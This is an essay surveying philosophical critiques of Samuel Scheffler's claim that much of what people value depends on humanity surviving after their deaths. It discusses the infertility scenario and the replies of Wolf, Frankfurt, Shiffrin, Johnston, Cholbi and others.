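# Critiques of Samuel Scheffler's collective afterlife thesis and his replies

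## What Scheffler claims and where it can be challenged

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler examines how far the things people care about depend on their expectation that humanity will outlive them. He uses "afterlife" to mean the collective afterlife, which is the continued existence of other human beings after one's own death, and he does not believe that anyone survives death.

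Scheffler first made the argument in *The Afterlife* (2012), two Tanner Lectures at the University of California, Berkeley, where the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Seana Valentine Shiffrin and Susan Wolf responded to it. *Death and the Afterlife* adds a third lecture, on why a life needs an end, as well as comments from those three and Niko Kolodny, and Scheffler's replies, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He returned to the theme in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), which Meijers and Wolters call "very much the sequel" in their review.

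The lectures contain no formal proof, but the argument in them runs roughly like this:

1. To value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, and to see reasons to act for its sake.
2. If we knew that humanity would perish soon after our own deaths, many of our projects would lose their hold on us.
3. This would happen even if nobody died early, so fear for the people we love cannot be the whole explanation.
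4. Much of what matters to us therefore depends on our confidence that others will live on after us.
5. Because extinction would strike us as a reason for losing heart, we also tacitly believe that the value of these things depends on humanity's actual survival.
6. The knowledge that we ourselves will die does no comparable damage. In one respect, then, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

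The first step rests on a distinction between valuing a thing and merely judging it valuable. Someone may think chess is a fine game without caring about it. To value chess, on Scheffler's account, she must also be prone to emotions that depend on how things go in chess, feel that those emotions are warranted, and treat facts about the game as reasons when she decides what to do. This lets him describe fairly exactly how people come to care less about a project. It matters less to someone if she sees weaker reasons to pursue it, if her feelings about it fade, or if she stops believing it worthwhile.

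### The two scenarios

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live a normal life span, but an asteroid destroys the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would react to this prospect with what he calls, in deliberate understatement, "profound dismay". He thinks few would dismiss it because they will not be there to see it, and few would decide whether to welcome the impact by adding up the joys and sufferings it will prevent.

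He then asks what would happen to their work. A cancer researcher would have two reasons to stop: a cure may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. He thinks the same would apply to other projects whose goals are distant or whose benefits come mostly over the long term, including much of science and medicine, political activism, institutional reform and environmental protection. He is less sure that novelists and composers would stop, though they usually have some future audience in mind. People would probably be less eager to have children.

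A sceptic may say that this is only ordinary means-end reasoning, since nobody keeps working for a goal she knows is out of reach. Scheffler accepts this about the researcher, but he is interested in the fact that, before the news, she was content to work for a cure she did not expect to live to see. Her work still had a point when she expected only her own death, but loses it when she expects everyone else to die too.

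The doomsday scenario is a flawed test, however, because everyone you love who is still alive on the thirtieth day dies suddenly, most of them too young, and horror at that could account for the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore adds the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*: no more children are born, everyone alive lives out a normal life, and humanity then ends. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short version of the argument for the *New York Times*, he says that if this prospect still appals us, we are dismayed simply because no new people will exist.

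Some experimental evidence supports his suspicion that the deaths draw attention away from everything else. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among British participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, only 23 per cent thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent made the bigger difference. When the catastrophe left its victims unable to have children instead of killing them, the figure was 47 per cent. In an American sample the shift was smaller, from 19 to 29 per cent, and narrowly missed statistical significance. So more people seem to attend to the end of humanity as such when the catastrophe kills no one, though they were still a minority in both countries.

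James imagines a world in which people lose interest in almost everything. The government opens porn shops to keep people interested in sex, and her narrator rarely takes pleasure in books, music, food or wine, and finds that pleasure hard to tell from pain. Part of this is easy to explain. Scheffler understands a tradition as a practice that people keep up to carry what they value beyond a single lifetime, and much of what they do within it loses its point when there is nobody to receive it.

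Reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal is a harder case, because the reward seems immediate. Scheffler suggests that we think of such pleasures as parts of a good human life, and that we tacitly picture a human life as having a place in a chain of generations. Without that chain, we cannot assume that the novel or the meal would be as rewarding. He presents this as a possibility and expects some readers to find it implausible. It is the most speculative part of his case, and the rest does not depend on it.

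The novel is weak evidence in any case. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that James attributes part of the social breakdown to hoarding by people who know that no younger generation will look after them, and that in Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film the fighting continues even after a child is born. Self-interest may therefore explain some of the breakdown. Scheffler claims no special authority for James, and he tries to exclude this factor by imagining robot carers who could keep the last generation comfortable. He finds it incredible that people would then await the end of humanity as calmly as they now await their own deaths. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, similarly simplifies the doomsday scenario by assuming that people go on meeting their obligations and that society does not fall apart.

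Scheffler assumes that people in the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become detached from them. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture. He says that he finds it plausible and hopes his audience does too, but he stipulates that it is true and does not try to prove it. The later steps of his argument are conditional on the conjecture, so a reader who thinks that people would be unhappy for a year and then carry on need not accept those steps.

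Even on the conjecture, some things would keep their importance:

- **Relief from severe pain.** This would matter to people in an infertile world just as it does now.
- **Friendship.** It would probably survive too, and might even matter more, though friends usually have interests outside the friendship that nourish it, and he finds the effect of losing those hard to predict.
- **The collective afterlife itself.** People who knew that humanity was ending would mind this very much, so its importance to them cannot depend on their confidence that it will continue.
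- **Moves within a game.** Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square was pointless, in the relevant sense, from the start, and extinction cannot make it more so. Whether anyone would still want to play is less clear, because part of the appeal of games is relief from things that really matter.

Much of the later criticism, beginning with Wolf's, amounts to an argument that this list should be a good deal longer.

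### Three kinds of dependence

The conjecture is about what people would think and feel. Scheffler distinguishes three theses to separate this from the question of whether they would be right. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things matter to us only because we are confident that there will be a collective afterlife, or matter as much as they do because of that confidence. The evaluative dependency thesis is that those things are in fact valuable only if there will be a collective afterlife. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we are justified in attaching importance to them only if there will be one.

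Scheffler links the three theses with a thought experiment about a drug. Suppose you have lost heart because you are convinced that humanity is about to end, and a drug could make you believe, falsely, that it will survive. After taking the drug, you would care about your activities again. Before taking it, though, you would not think it was about to make them valuable again, which suggests that you take their value to depend on whether humanity really survives. Now suppose an all-powerful being offers you a choice between the drug and humanity's actual survival, together with a justified belief in it. Scheffler assumes that we would not regard these as equally good ways of making things matter. Under the drug, you would care about your work but be mistaken to care, and to the extent that you see it this way, you also accept the justificatory thesis.

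All of this depends on the idea that extinction would give people a reason to lose heart, rather than merely cause them to. A mineral deficiency might also weaken someone's confidence in her work, but she would not treat the deficiency as a reason why her work mattered less.

The conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It indirectly supports the claim that we tacitly accept the other two, but they may still be false. A critic can grant every detail of the drug story and reply that the people in it are wrong about what their work is worth. Scheffler thinks this reply is implausible for cancer research, or for efforts to keep a particular tradition alive. He is less certain about intellectual work. If a historian loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, he may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that its value always depended on human history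 continuing. Scheffler is tempted by the second description but offers little argument for it, and his case is most open to challenge here.

This distinction is easy to overlook. In a piece for IEET reconstructing the argument, the philosopher John Danaher openly sets the three theses aside and concludes from our intuitive reactions that our lives would lose much of their value without a collective afterlife. Because this conclusion is about value itself, he needs a premise that such reactions warrant beliefs about what is valuable, and he adds one. Scheffler's more guarded version doesn't need that premise, but its conclusion is weaker.

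Scheffler's comparative claim is that in one respect humanity's survival matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He means that our ability to go on caring about other things depends more on our confidence in humanity's survival than on our confidence in our own. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet hardly anyone finds life's activities pointless for that reason. According to his conjecture, we would find them pointless if we learned that nobody would come after us. Scheffler also thinks that in some situations we would work harder to save humanity than to save ourselves, but that is not his main point. He denies that we are in general more concerned about humanity than about ourselves, and he does not play down the terror of death.

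### Whose reactions, and what they show

Throughout the lectures Scheffler describes what "we" would feel. He borrows from the philosopher David Lewis a "wait-and-see" use of the word, in which a speaker makes a broad claim and falls back on a narrower one if challenged. Scheffler is readier than Lewis to narrow his claim from the outset, since he is describing his own attitudes and those of anyone who shares them, however many people that may be. He also restricts the group at the start to people who do not believe in a personal afterlife. Believers might find the end of life on earth less threatening, though he supposes that even they would lose interest in curing cancer.

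As a result, nobody can refute him just by reporting that she would carry on as before, but the argument also becomes less interesting as the group shrinks. Hiller objects that the restriction leaves out many people who might well regard ordinary human mortality as a catastrophe, and that leaving them out makes the comparison in the last step look stronger than it is.

Critics have raised three different questions about the argument, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. One is how people would react to the prospect of human extinction, which is a psychological question. Scheffler relies on his own expectations and, in the newspaper essay, on those of most people he has discussed it with. Surveys give him partial support. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of their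 American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while between 21 and 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad. The second figure is higher than one would guess from his remark that few of us would be indifferent. But the respondents were judging an outcome, and most of them pictured a catastrophe full of suffering. Nobody has measured whether people in a quietly ageing world would abandon their research or stop enjoying dinner.

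How people ought to react is an ethical question that no survey could settle. Timmerman accepts that people might lose heart as Scheffler predicts but argues that they often should not, and Wolf argues something similar. This criticism applies to the evaluative and justificatory theses, but not to the attitudinal thesis, which concerns only what we would feel.

Scheffler takes our dismay at the end of humanity, supposing we would feel it, as a sign that we care about more than our own experiences, that we want more than the best overall consequences, and that we want what we value to last. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, notes that Scheffler's wording is cautious: the reaction "suggests" or "highlights" these features of our outlook. Cholbi argues that people with none of these features would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues. If Cholbi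 is right, two people could feel the same dismay and still disagree about almost everything that makes a life worth living.

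## Would it be reasonable to lose heart if humanity were about to end?

Even if the afterlife conjecture is right, and people in the infertility scenario would lose faith in much of what they were doing, they might be wrong to lose it. Scheffler leaves open whether the historian of Bulgaria has made a mistake or a discovery, and he is just as unsure about a political philosopher who no longer sees the point of writing another article on liberty and equality.

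Their loss of confidence doesn't show which description is right. A historian with severe depression may also lose confidence in his research, and nobody concludes that the research has become worthless. To show that the historian in the infertile world has made a discovery, Scheffler needs to say what the work has lost. For the cancer researcher this is easy, because there will soon be no more patients. But whatever the historian finds out about the Balkan Wars will still be true, and people will be able to read it for several decades.

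### Wolf and the boy who stopped doing his homework

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this is billions of years away. Scheffler discusses the scene because it poses a problem for his own view. He thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural life, which raises the question of why humanity's distant end leaves us calm. Scheffler takes it as a fact that it usually does. In his view, we don't need humanity to be immortal to stay calm, but we do need it to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period after we die. He is not sure that we have a reason for this. He guesses that we cannot fit billions of years into the frame we use to judge what matters from day to day, and so hardly know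 how to think about them.

Wolf, in her commentary "The Significance of Doomsday", draws the opposite lesson from Alvy. Going by the account in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will certainly end one day, and Alvy is wrong to treat this as a reason not to do his homework.
2. So the fact that humanity will end does not by itself make an activity pointless.
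3. A near end gives people a reason to stop only if it removes something the activity needs and a distant end would leave in place, such as time to finish it or people to benefit from it.
4. Even if the end were near, people would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".
5. So although the news would disorient us at first, we would have no good reason to go on despairing, and in due course we should "snap out of it".

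The reviewer does not state the third step explicitly, but without something like it the verdict on Alvy would not apply to people facing humanity's imminent end. Wolf thinks those people could still have meaningful lives, though she does not expect them to be happy.

Scheffler accepts the verdict on Alvy, so he must resist the third step. He could say that an activity also needs a place in an ongoing human history, which Alvy's homework has and the last generation's work would lack. But the last generation also has a place in human history, at its end. Scheffler would have to explain why being at the end is so bad, and how long before it people must live for it not to undermine their activities. His guess about our trouble with large numbers explains why we are calm but does not show that we are right to be. If we are calm only because we cannot grasp a billion years, someone who grasped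 it better might agree with Alvy.

This is awkward for someone who thinks we would treat extinction as a *reason* to lose heart, and not just a cause of it. If it is a reason, we should be able to at least partly explain why an end in eighty years is a reason to lose heart and an end in a billion years is not.

For some projects, it is easy to explain why a near end to humanity would matter more than a distant one. A cancer cure that helps people for a million years does far more good than one that helps them for thirty days, and the patients it helps lose nothing if humanity ends after those million years. The same is true of earthquake protection, another of Scheffler's examples. Wolf can accept this, since a near end would deprive these projects of most of the people they were meant to help. The dispute is about work whose benefits do not accumulate over the centuries, and Scheffler was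 already unsure about such work.

Homework is not a very good test of that dispute. Schoolwork prepares a child for adult life, so if the world ends just after Alvy dies of old age, he will still have had a use for arithmetic. The philosopher Mark Johnston (2014), reviewing the book for the *Boston Review*, imagines Alvy reading in his physics book that the universe will end in six months. Alvy would then have good reason to ignore his homework but, as Johnston notes, he would also be about to die himself. A better test might be someone who takes up ancient Greek at seventy-five. She has no career to advance and no plans to publish, and she will not have long to enjoy it whatever happens to the rest of humanity. If Greek is worth learning for her now, it is difficult to see why it would be less worthwhile in an infertile world.

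Many people have also lived with the thought that the end might be close. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Scheffler and his critics look for examples in recent novels and films when religious writers discussed the same problems for centuries. He says that biblical writers often assumed human life might end soon or at a time nobody could know, and that they insisted on compassion and help for people in distress with this in mind. This gives Wolf some support, since people who thought the end might be near evidently saw reasons to act well. But the support is limited, because they also believed in a God who would outlast the world, whereas Scheffler is mainly describing people who expect only that other people will live on after they die.

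### Does a painter need posterity?

Frankfurt thinks that much more would keep its importance than Scheffler allows. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, quotes him as extending the list of things that would still matter from comfort and pleasure to everything we value for its own sake. Oxford University Press's study questions on Frankfurt's commentary, *How the Afterlife Matters*, include music, friendship and creative activity among his examples. An artist may find it "enormously satisfying" to produce a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel, even if nobody will be left to admire it. Frankfurt also sees a possible benefit in losing the future, because people might attend more closely to what is good in the activity itself.

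Frankfurt makes two claims. The first is a prediction that the artist would be satisfied, which counts against the afterlife conjecture if it is true. The second is that when we value something for its own sake, its value to us does not depend entirely on the importance of something else. This is plausible, but it proves less than Frankfurt wants. A couple may value their anniversary dinner for its own sake, but if one of them has been deceiving the other for years, the dinner is worth much less than the other believes. Some things are good in themselves only under certain conditions, and Scheffler can say that a human future is one of the conditions for painting. Frankfurt has shown that a picture need not be useful to posterity, but its value might still depend on posterity in some other way.

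In the dinner case, however, the deception matters because the couple were celebrating something that was not there. Scheffler needs a similar explanation for the painting, and Altshuler tries to provide one.

Altshuler begins by separating the value we see in an object from the value we see in making or sustaining it. Someone may still believe that philosophy is intrinsically valuable and yet see no point in producing more of it. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death, before anyone can find the scroll. He suspects that most of us, in Frankfurt's place, would not write the response to Scheffler. Creative work is hard, and an artist could have a strong desire to express herself and still be unable to make herself do it. Altshuler thinks intrinsically valuable work would suffer more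 than routine work, because faddish work would help someone's career as much as ever, provided the institutions that hire people were still running.

So far this is an argument about motivation. Altshuler describes the castaway's condition as a strange, though not uncommon, "motivational paralysis". Someone who believes her work is worth doing but cannot get started has not discovered that it is worthless, so Frankfurt could accept the whole island story and still keep his view about value.

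Altshuler's other argument, which does concern value, is that an audience is part of what makes creative work an achievement. For philosophers, he argues, peer review is more than a means to publication, because the quality of their work only becomes evident when others appreciate it. The audience can be imaginary, but an imaginary audience is harder to take seriously when you know there will be no real one.

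Frankfurt can reply that an audience of contemporaries would be enough, and Altshuler anticipates this. He tentatively suggests that the audience must lie in the future because only lasting approval can distinguish good work from a fad, and because a creative work gets part of its value from contributing to an ongoing conversation. Neither point is very convincing in the infertility scenario. The youngest people could go on reading a new novel for eighty years or so, longer than most novels are read now, and a conversation can continue as long as two people are alive. A novelist who hoped to be read in three hundred years would lose something real. But few novelists have good grounds for that hope today, and we don't usually consider the others' work a waste of time.

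Some work would even matter more in the infertility scenario. Altshuler observes that protecting the African rhino from human beings could become more urgent if humans were dying out, because the project would have a clear end in sight. Caring for the old would presumably also become more important, since there would be no younger people to do it later. Both examples suggest that people in an infertile world would still have reason to work, but on different things.

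### How much Scheffler's replies defend

In "Death, Value, and the Afterlife: Responses", his reply to commentators, Scheffler concedes a point about the asymmetry between near and distant extinction. He writes, "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem" (quoted by Berel Dov Lerner, 2015, in *Philosophy in Review*).

This admission does little harm to the attitudinal thesis but much more to the claim that the despair would be justified. One can predict that people would despair at a near end but not at a distant one without knowing why, just as one can predict that people will fear flying more than driving. But if nothing justifies treating the two cases differently, then either Alvy was right to see no point in his homework or the last generation would be wrong to give up on their own activities. Scheffler does not think Alvy was right, so for activities that don't need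 a long future, he has defended the prediction without answering Wolf's objection about value.

Peter Stone (2014), reviewing the book for *Metapsychology*, makes a more general complaint. He acknowledges that Scheffler, in his replies, calls the lectures "exploratory and speculative", but he thinks Scheffler often defends his position merely by denying that anyone can be certain of the opposite. For example, Scheffler says in the lectures that we cannot assume we know what a good life would consist of in an infertile world. Stone answers that such uncertainty does not support Scheffler's own view. Stone seems right about value. If I do not know whether a meal would be as rewarding in humanity's last years, I have no more reason to expect a bad meal than a good one. The complaint is less fair to the afterlife conjecture, which Scheffler openly stipulates.

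According to Lerner, Scheffler concedes under pressure that the mere persistence of human beings might not be enough if we expected our successors and their values to be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". But if the quality of the future matters as well as its existence, Scheffler has to say what quality he means, and one natural answer would be disastrous for his position.

### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

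Johnston points out that some human futures would be as demoralising as no future at all. Our descendants might be Mafia-like families fighting each other across the galaxy, docile food for hungry aliens, or people who did nothing but take part in reality shows. If the prospect of extinction shows that our efforts need a human future, the prospect of these futures seems to show that our efforts need a good one, in which at least some people live lives with value in them. Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler would accept this stronger claim, but he does not see how anyone could comfortably accept only the weaker one, that humanity needs a future of some kind.

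Humanity will end, which is a problem for the stronger claim. If the claim is true, the last people's lives will have no value, because they will have no successors. The lives of the people just before them will then have no value either, because their successors' lives have none, and so on back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which can pay its investors only as long as new ones keep joining. He gives the example of a dinner guest who said that nobody can flourish unless her children do. Because the last people will have no children, that would mean nobody has ever flourished.

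Whether Scheffler faces this problem depends on what he thinks a life needs. Suppose, in an example that neither Johnston nor Scheffler uses, that humanity lasts for exactly 100 generations.

| What a life needs in order to have value | Generations whose lives have value |
|---|---|
| Valuable lives in some later generation | None |
| At least ten later generations | 1 to 90 |
| At least one later generation | 1 to 99 |

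If humanity ends with generation 100 and a life is valuable only if it has valuable successors, then the lives of generation 100 are not valuable. Generation 99 then has no valuable successors, so its lives are not valuable either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first generation. If a life instead needs ten further generations, whatever those lives are like, generations 91 to 100 fail the requirement, but generation 90 and every earlier one meet it.

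Scheffler's remark that humanity need only survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period suggests something like the ten-generation rule with a vaguer number. That avoids the regress, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and it is odd that the lives of generation 90 should have value because of ten later generations whose own lives have none. His remark about depravity makes this a little less odd. The members of generation 95 might be kind and curious people who look after what they have inherited, and these qualities do not depend on who comes after them. So he can require decent successors without restarting the regress.

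A better way out is to stop treating value as all or nothing. Scheffler often says only that things would matter *less*. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each generation's lives have one unit of value of their own, plus half the value of the next generation's lives. Writing V(n) for the value of generation n:

V(n) = 1 + ½ V(n + 1), with V(101) = 0.

Generation 100 then has a value of 1, generation 99 has 1.5 and generation 98 has 1.75. The figure approaches 2 for earlier generations and is already 1.999 by generation 90. Each generation's value depends partly on the value of its successors' lives, as Johnston's examples suggest it should, yet no generation's value collapses. The last people lose about half of what they would otherwise have had, while people ten generations earlier lose almost nothing. If value works like this, Alvy should do his homework, and people facing a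 near end have lost something substantial but not everything. That would at least begin to solve the Alvy Singer problem.

All of this depends on each generation having one unit of value regardless of the future. If that unit were zero, every generation's value would be zero, and Johnston's regress would return. So Scheffler needs some things to be worth having whether or not anyone comes afterwards.

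Johnston thinks it would be a "terrible mistake" to let the end of humanity demoralise us, because there would still be plenty to value. He lists eating and drinking, moving one's body, using one's mind, conversation, love, games, nature, music and stories. The joy we take in these is "self-standing" because it does not need the future to make it legitimate. He also sees value in helping people who are in distress now, and in being thankful for what human beings have already had. Such thankfulness might sustain even the last people. Horror would mute it, but it would not be wrong to feel it, just as it is not wrong for a dying person to be thankful for their life.

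He believes that joy refutes both the stronger claim and the weaker one. This is convincing against the stronger claim, because people have had legitimate joys even though humanity will not last for ever, so legitimate joy cannot require an endless chain of good lives. It is less convincing against the weaker claim, because the joys we know about belong to people who had successors, and they cannot show what a good meal would be worth to people who had none. But Scheffler already counts relief from pain and, more tentatively, friendship among the things that would keep their importance. If it is worth comforting a frightened friend in the last year of human history, the lives of the last generation have some value, and the regress cannot start.

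The historian of Bulgaria would still be reasonable to look for something else to do if he was hoping to contribute to a discipline that would build on his work for centuries, since he has lost that. But if he wanted to know why Bulgaria attacked its own allies in 1913, he can still find out and tell anyone who is curious.

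## Would it be irrational not to care whether humanity survives?

Someone who keeps learning Greek in an infertile world can still care that humanity is ending. A widower who goes back to his choir after a few months still minds that his wife is dead, and people who took Wolf's advice to "snap out of it" could likewise still think humanity's end was terrible. An indifferent person, by contrast, hears that no more children will be born and thinks it has nothing to do with him.

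Scheffler thinks indifference to humanity's survival would be rare, but he doesn't argue that it would be self-contradictory. Hiller notes that our behaviour suggests we may not value future generations much at all. Scheffler's explanation is that we take humanity's survival for granted and so rarely find out how much we care about it.

Scheffler also sets a fairly low bar for attitudes of this kind to count as rational. He imagines a critic who says it is irrational to take comfort in the thought that our friends will outlive and remember us, since they will soon be dead too. He replies that if we make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief, "the basis for criticism is obscure". Someone indifferent to humanity's survival can give the same defence, so to show that he is irrational we would have to find an error in his reasoning or a false belief behind it.

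### Does indifference undermine itself?

Scheffler does not offer an argument that indifference is incoherent, but his dependency theses suggest one:

1. You value some activity X.
2. You accept that X is valuable only if humanity has a future.
3. If you value something, you have reason to care about whatever its value depends on.
4. So you have reason to care whether humanity has a future.

The third step fits Scheffler's account of valuing, which holds that valuing something makes us emotionally vulnerable to how it fares. A curator who values a watercolour and knows that damp would ruin it can hardly be indifferent to news that the roof is leaking. Likewise, an engineer who values her work on earthquake protection, and thinks it worthwhile only because of the people it will protect, can hardly be indifferent to what happens to those people.

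The argument does not quite establish that anyone must care about humanity. The engineer could also escape the inconsistency by ceasing to value her work, or by deciding that it is worthwhile for some other reason. Nor does the argument apply to people who reject the second step. Frankfurt's painter rejects it for her painting, and a man whose life consists of friendships, crosswords and long walks may reject it for everything he does. The afterlife conjecture suggests that many of us tacitly accept the second step, but if this man thinks it over and finds that he doesn't, the argument does not show that he has made a mistake.

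Even when the argument succeeds, it supports only derivative concern, like that of the curator who cares about the roof for the sake of the picture. In Altshuler's *The Significance of Future Generations*, imagining extinction is meant to reveal both that much of our valuing depends on confidence in humanity's survival and that the survival and flourishing of future generations matters to us. The argument above uses the first claim to support a weak version of the second. Scheffler also thinks that the collective afterlife matters to us in its own right, and he needs a further argument for that.

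One might also have the opposite worry, that if everything's value depended on humanity having a future, nothing would matter in an infertile world, including humanity's extinction. The last generation would then have no reason to write novels or to grieve over the extinction.

Scheffler avoids this because the collective afterlife is one of his exceptions. He says it matters to us "whether there will be an afterlife or not". This implies that the last generation would mind the loss, but not yet that they would be right to mind it.

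A pianist who loses the use of her hands in an accident may lose interest in the sonatas she was going to record. But she still has an excellent reason to care about the loss, because without the accident she would have had the sonatas and much else. We measure a loss against what would otherwise have happened, so the loss of humanity's future could be very serious even if it left little of value behind.

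Scheffler makes his position harder to defend when he says that, without a human future, our grip on the notion of something's mattering would be insecure. If the last people lost that notion completely, they could not regard anything as a loss. But he says only that their grip would be insecure, and he expects people in an infertile world to go on caring about pain and friendship, so they would presumably still have the notion.

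### What our dismay is supposed to show

If indifference to humanity's survival is not incoherent, what reason do the rest of us have to care? Scheffler starts with the dismay he thinks we would feel if we learned that humanity would soon die out, and infers the values that would explain it.

Scheffler infers that we are not experientialists, who hold that only experiences matter or have value. We would be dismayed by something that will happen after we die, which we will never experience. One might object that we would experience the dread beforehand. He answers that we would dread the event only because it already mattered to us.

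Scheffler also infers that we are not pure consequentialists, who care only about bringing about the best overall results, since few of us would weigh the good and bad effects before deciding how to feel. He acknowledges that we might simply jump to a conclusion about the balance, but he finds this implausible and doesn't argue against it.

Finally, he thinks our dismay reveals a conservatism about value, the idea that to value something is normally to want it preserved. People make wills partly for this reason, so that they can go on helping what they care about after they die. Scheffler says the link between valuing something and wanting it preserved is close to conceptual, though he allows that there may be "very special cases" in which someone values a thing without caring whether it lasts.

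In her commentary, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", Shiffrin doubts that conservatism is the right explanation. Her main distinction is between preserving the things we value and preserving the practice of valuing. According to *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a blogger's notes on her commentary and Kolodny's, she largely accepts the afterlife conjecture but points out that some valuable things, including our own lives, ought to end. Values also change over time, and we can accept this even when we regret losing the old ones. She suggests that doomsday dismays us because the whole human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing" would stop, and valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons".

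Suppose one village choir breaks up because its members find they prefer chamber music, and another because its hall has burned down. Both choirs are gone, so a simple conservative should regret both losses equally. Shiffrin can explain why the second loss seems worse. The members of the first choir had a reason to stop, and they are still making music.

She also imagines that human beings die out but are followed by another rational species that "appreciated what we valued and why". She finds this less troubling than doomsday. Scheffler discusses a similar case in a footnote. He accepts that the new species might be some comfort, but doubts that we would think its existence as good as our own survival, because he thinks we want human beings to continue even though their values will change in ways we cannot predict. But if we mainly want valuing to continue, it shouldn't matter much whether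 human beings do it.

Another of Shiffrin's examples poses a problem for Scheffler. Suppose we discovered that aliens had created us quite recently and planted the evidence of our long history. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that we had no future. Scheffler suggests that our activities get some of their value from their place in an ongoing human history. If that were the main reason the lack of a future dismayed us, we would expect learning that nearly all of that history never happened to trouble us more than Shiffrin thinks it would.

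Scheffler responds to her on pages 192 to 195 of the book. Cholbi comments in a footnote that Scheffler "seems to backtrack" there on how fundamental conservatism, non-experientialism and non-consequentialism are to our reactions. If Cholbi is right, this does not weaken the three dependency theses, because none of them mentions these features, but it leaves Scheffler with less of an explanation for why we would be dismayed.

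### Could a consequentialist be just as dismayed?

Cholbi argues that people without these values would have just as much reason to want humanity to continue. He begins with an ambiguity in experientialism. Our dismay may show that each of us cares about more than his own experiences, but it doesn't show that we care about anything other than *somebody's* experiences. Cholbi suggests that we might be dismayed on behalf of the last generation, who will see their projects fail and their friends die, and whose own deaths may deprive them of good experiences.

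Cholbi's explanation works well for the asteroid scenario but less well for the infertility scenario. Nobody dies early in that scenario, and much of the last generation's distress would be about the end of humanity, which is what Cholbi is trying to explain. Timmerman suggests a simpler explanation, that an experientialist could be dismayed because the world will contain far fewer good experiences than he expected, even if nobody suffers.

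Cholbi concedes that our first reaction would probably not involve calculating consequences, but he thinks such calculations would matter once we had to make a decision. Suppose that environmental damage was shrinking the population, and that any further generations we managed to secure would have lives barely worth living. No reasonable person, he says, would ignore how badly off those people would be. We might still reject securing those generations on other grounds, for example because it would use them merely as a means of keeping our own values going. Scheffler's inference looks weak here, because how quickly we react is poor evidence of why we react. A chess player who cares only about winning may recoil from a blunder before she has calculated anything.

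Cholbi's discussion of conservatism turns on the direction of the link between valuing and preserving. He considers two claims:

- **To value something is to want to preserve it.** Cholbi thinks a person could deny this without misunderstanding what valuing is. Childhood, for instance, may be a valuable stage of life, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child for ever.
- **To want to preserve something is to value it.** This is much harder to deny, because we would be puzzled by someone who wanted to save a thing but saw no value in it. But a consequentialist can accept it too, since she may want a tradition to last simply because it keeps producing good results.

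The second claim also can't persuade the indifferent person, because he doesn't want to preserve humanity. To persuade him, we would have to start from the things he does value and show that he must want them to last, which requires the first claim.

Cholbi responds similarly to Scheffler's idea that we want a "personalized" relation to the future, so that it seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. This idea may appeal to people who see their lives as stories that others will carry on. The philosopher Galen Strawson says he does not experience his life this way and has little sense that his present self will be there in the distant future. Cholbi thinks people like Strawson can still hope for humanity's survival, because a longer human history may contain more good.

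This makes indifference to humanity's survival harder to defend, since a person can reject everything distinctive in Scheffler's outlook and still have reason to care. But Cholbi admits that the consequentialist's reason depends on the future being good overall. A consequentialist who expected the future to be mostly miserable ought to welcome humanity's extinction.

### Attachment, instinct and bad endings

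Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, takes Scheffler's main idea to be that our lives get meaning from contributing to the well-being of later generations. Many critics reply that helping ourselves and the people we already love would give our lives enough meaning. Metz argues that much of the meaning in our lives comes from our attachment to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we contribute to it. For example, a retired postman may have done nothing for the people of the twenty-third century and still be glad to think of them.

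This avoids some of the difficulties in the previous section. Even if Wolf is right that people in an infertile world could still create beauty and help each other, they would have lost something they were attached to, just as the widower has lost his wife however well the choir sings. But we can't demand attachment of everyone. If Metz is right, the indifferent man is missing a source of meaning, and we may feel sorry for him, but that doesn't make him irrational.

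Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Frankfurt's view that the significance of our concern for humanity's survival may be little more than that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires". In the lectures, Scheffler discusses a related desire, for people we care about to outlive us, and says that an evolutionary explanation would not make it less genuine, just as parental love is still love whatever its origins. That seems right, but a desire can be genuine even if people who lack it are making no mistake.

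The philosopher Jens Johansson, in *The Importance of a Good Ending* (2015), raises the possibility that we are reacting to a *bad* ending. One could test this by imagining two cases in which humanity ends on the same date. In one, people become infertile and despair. In the other, they have abolished war and poverty and have freely agreed, without regret, to be the last generation. If the second case troubled us no more than the peaceful death of a very old woman, that would suggest we care more about how humanity ends than how soon. On Shiffrin's view, we would also expect to react differently to the two cases, since only the second group has a reason for stopping.

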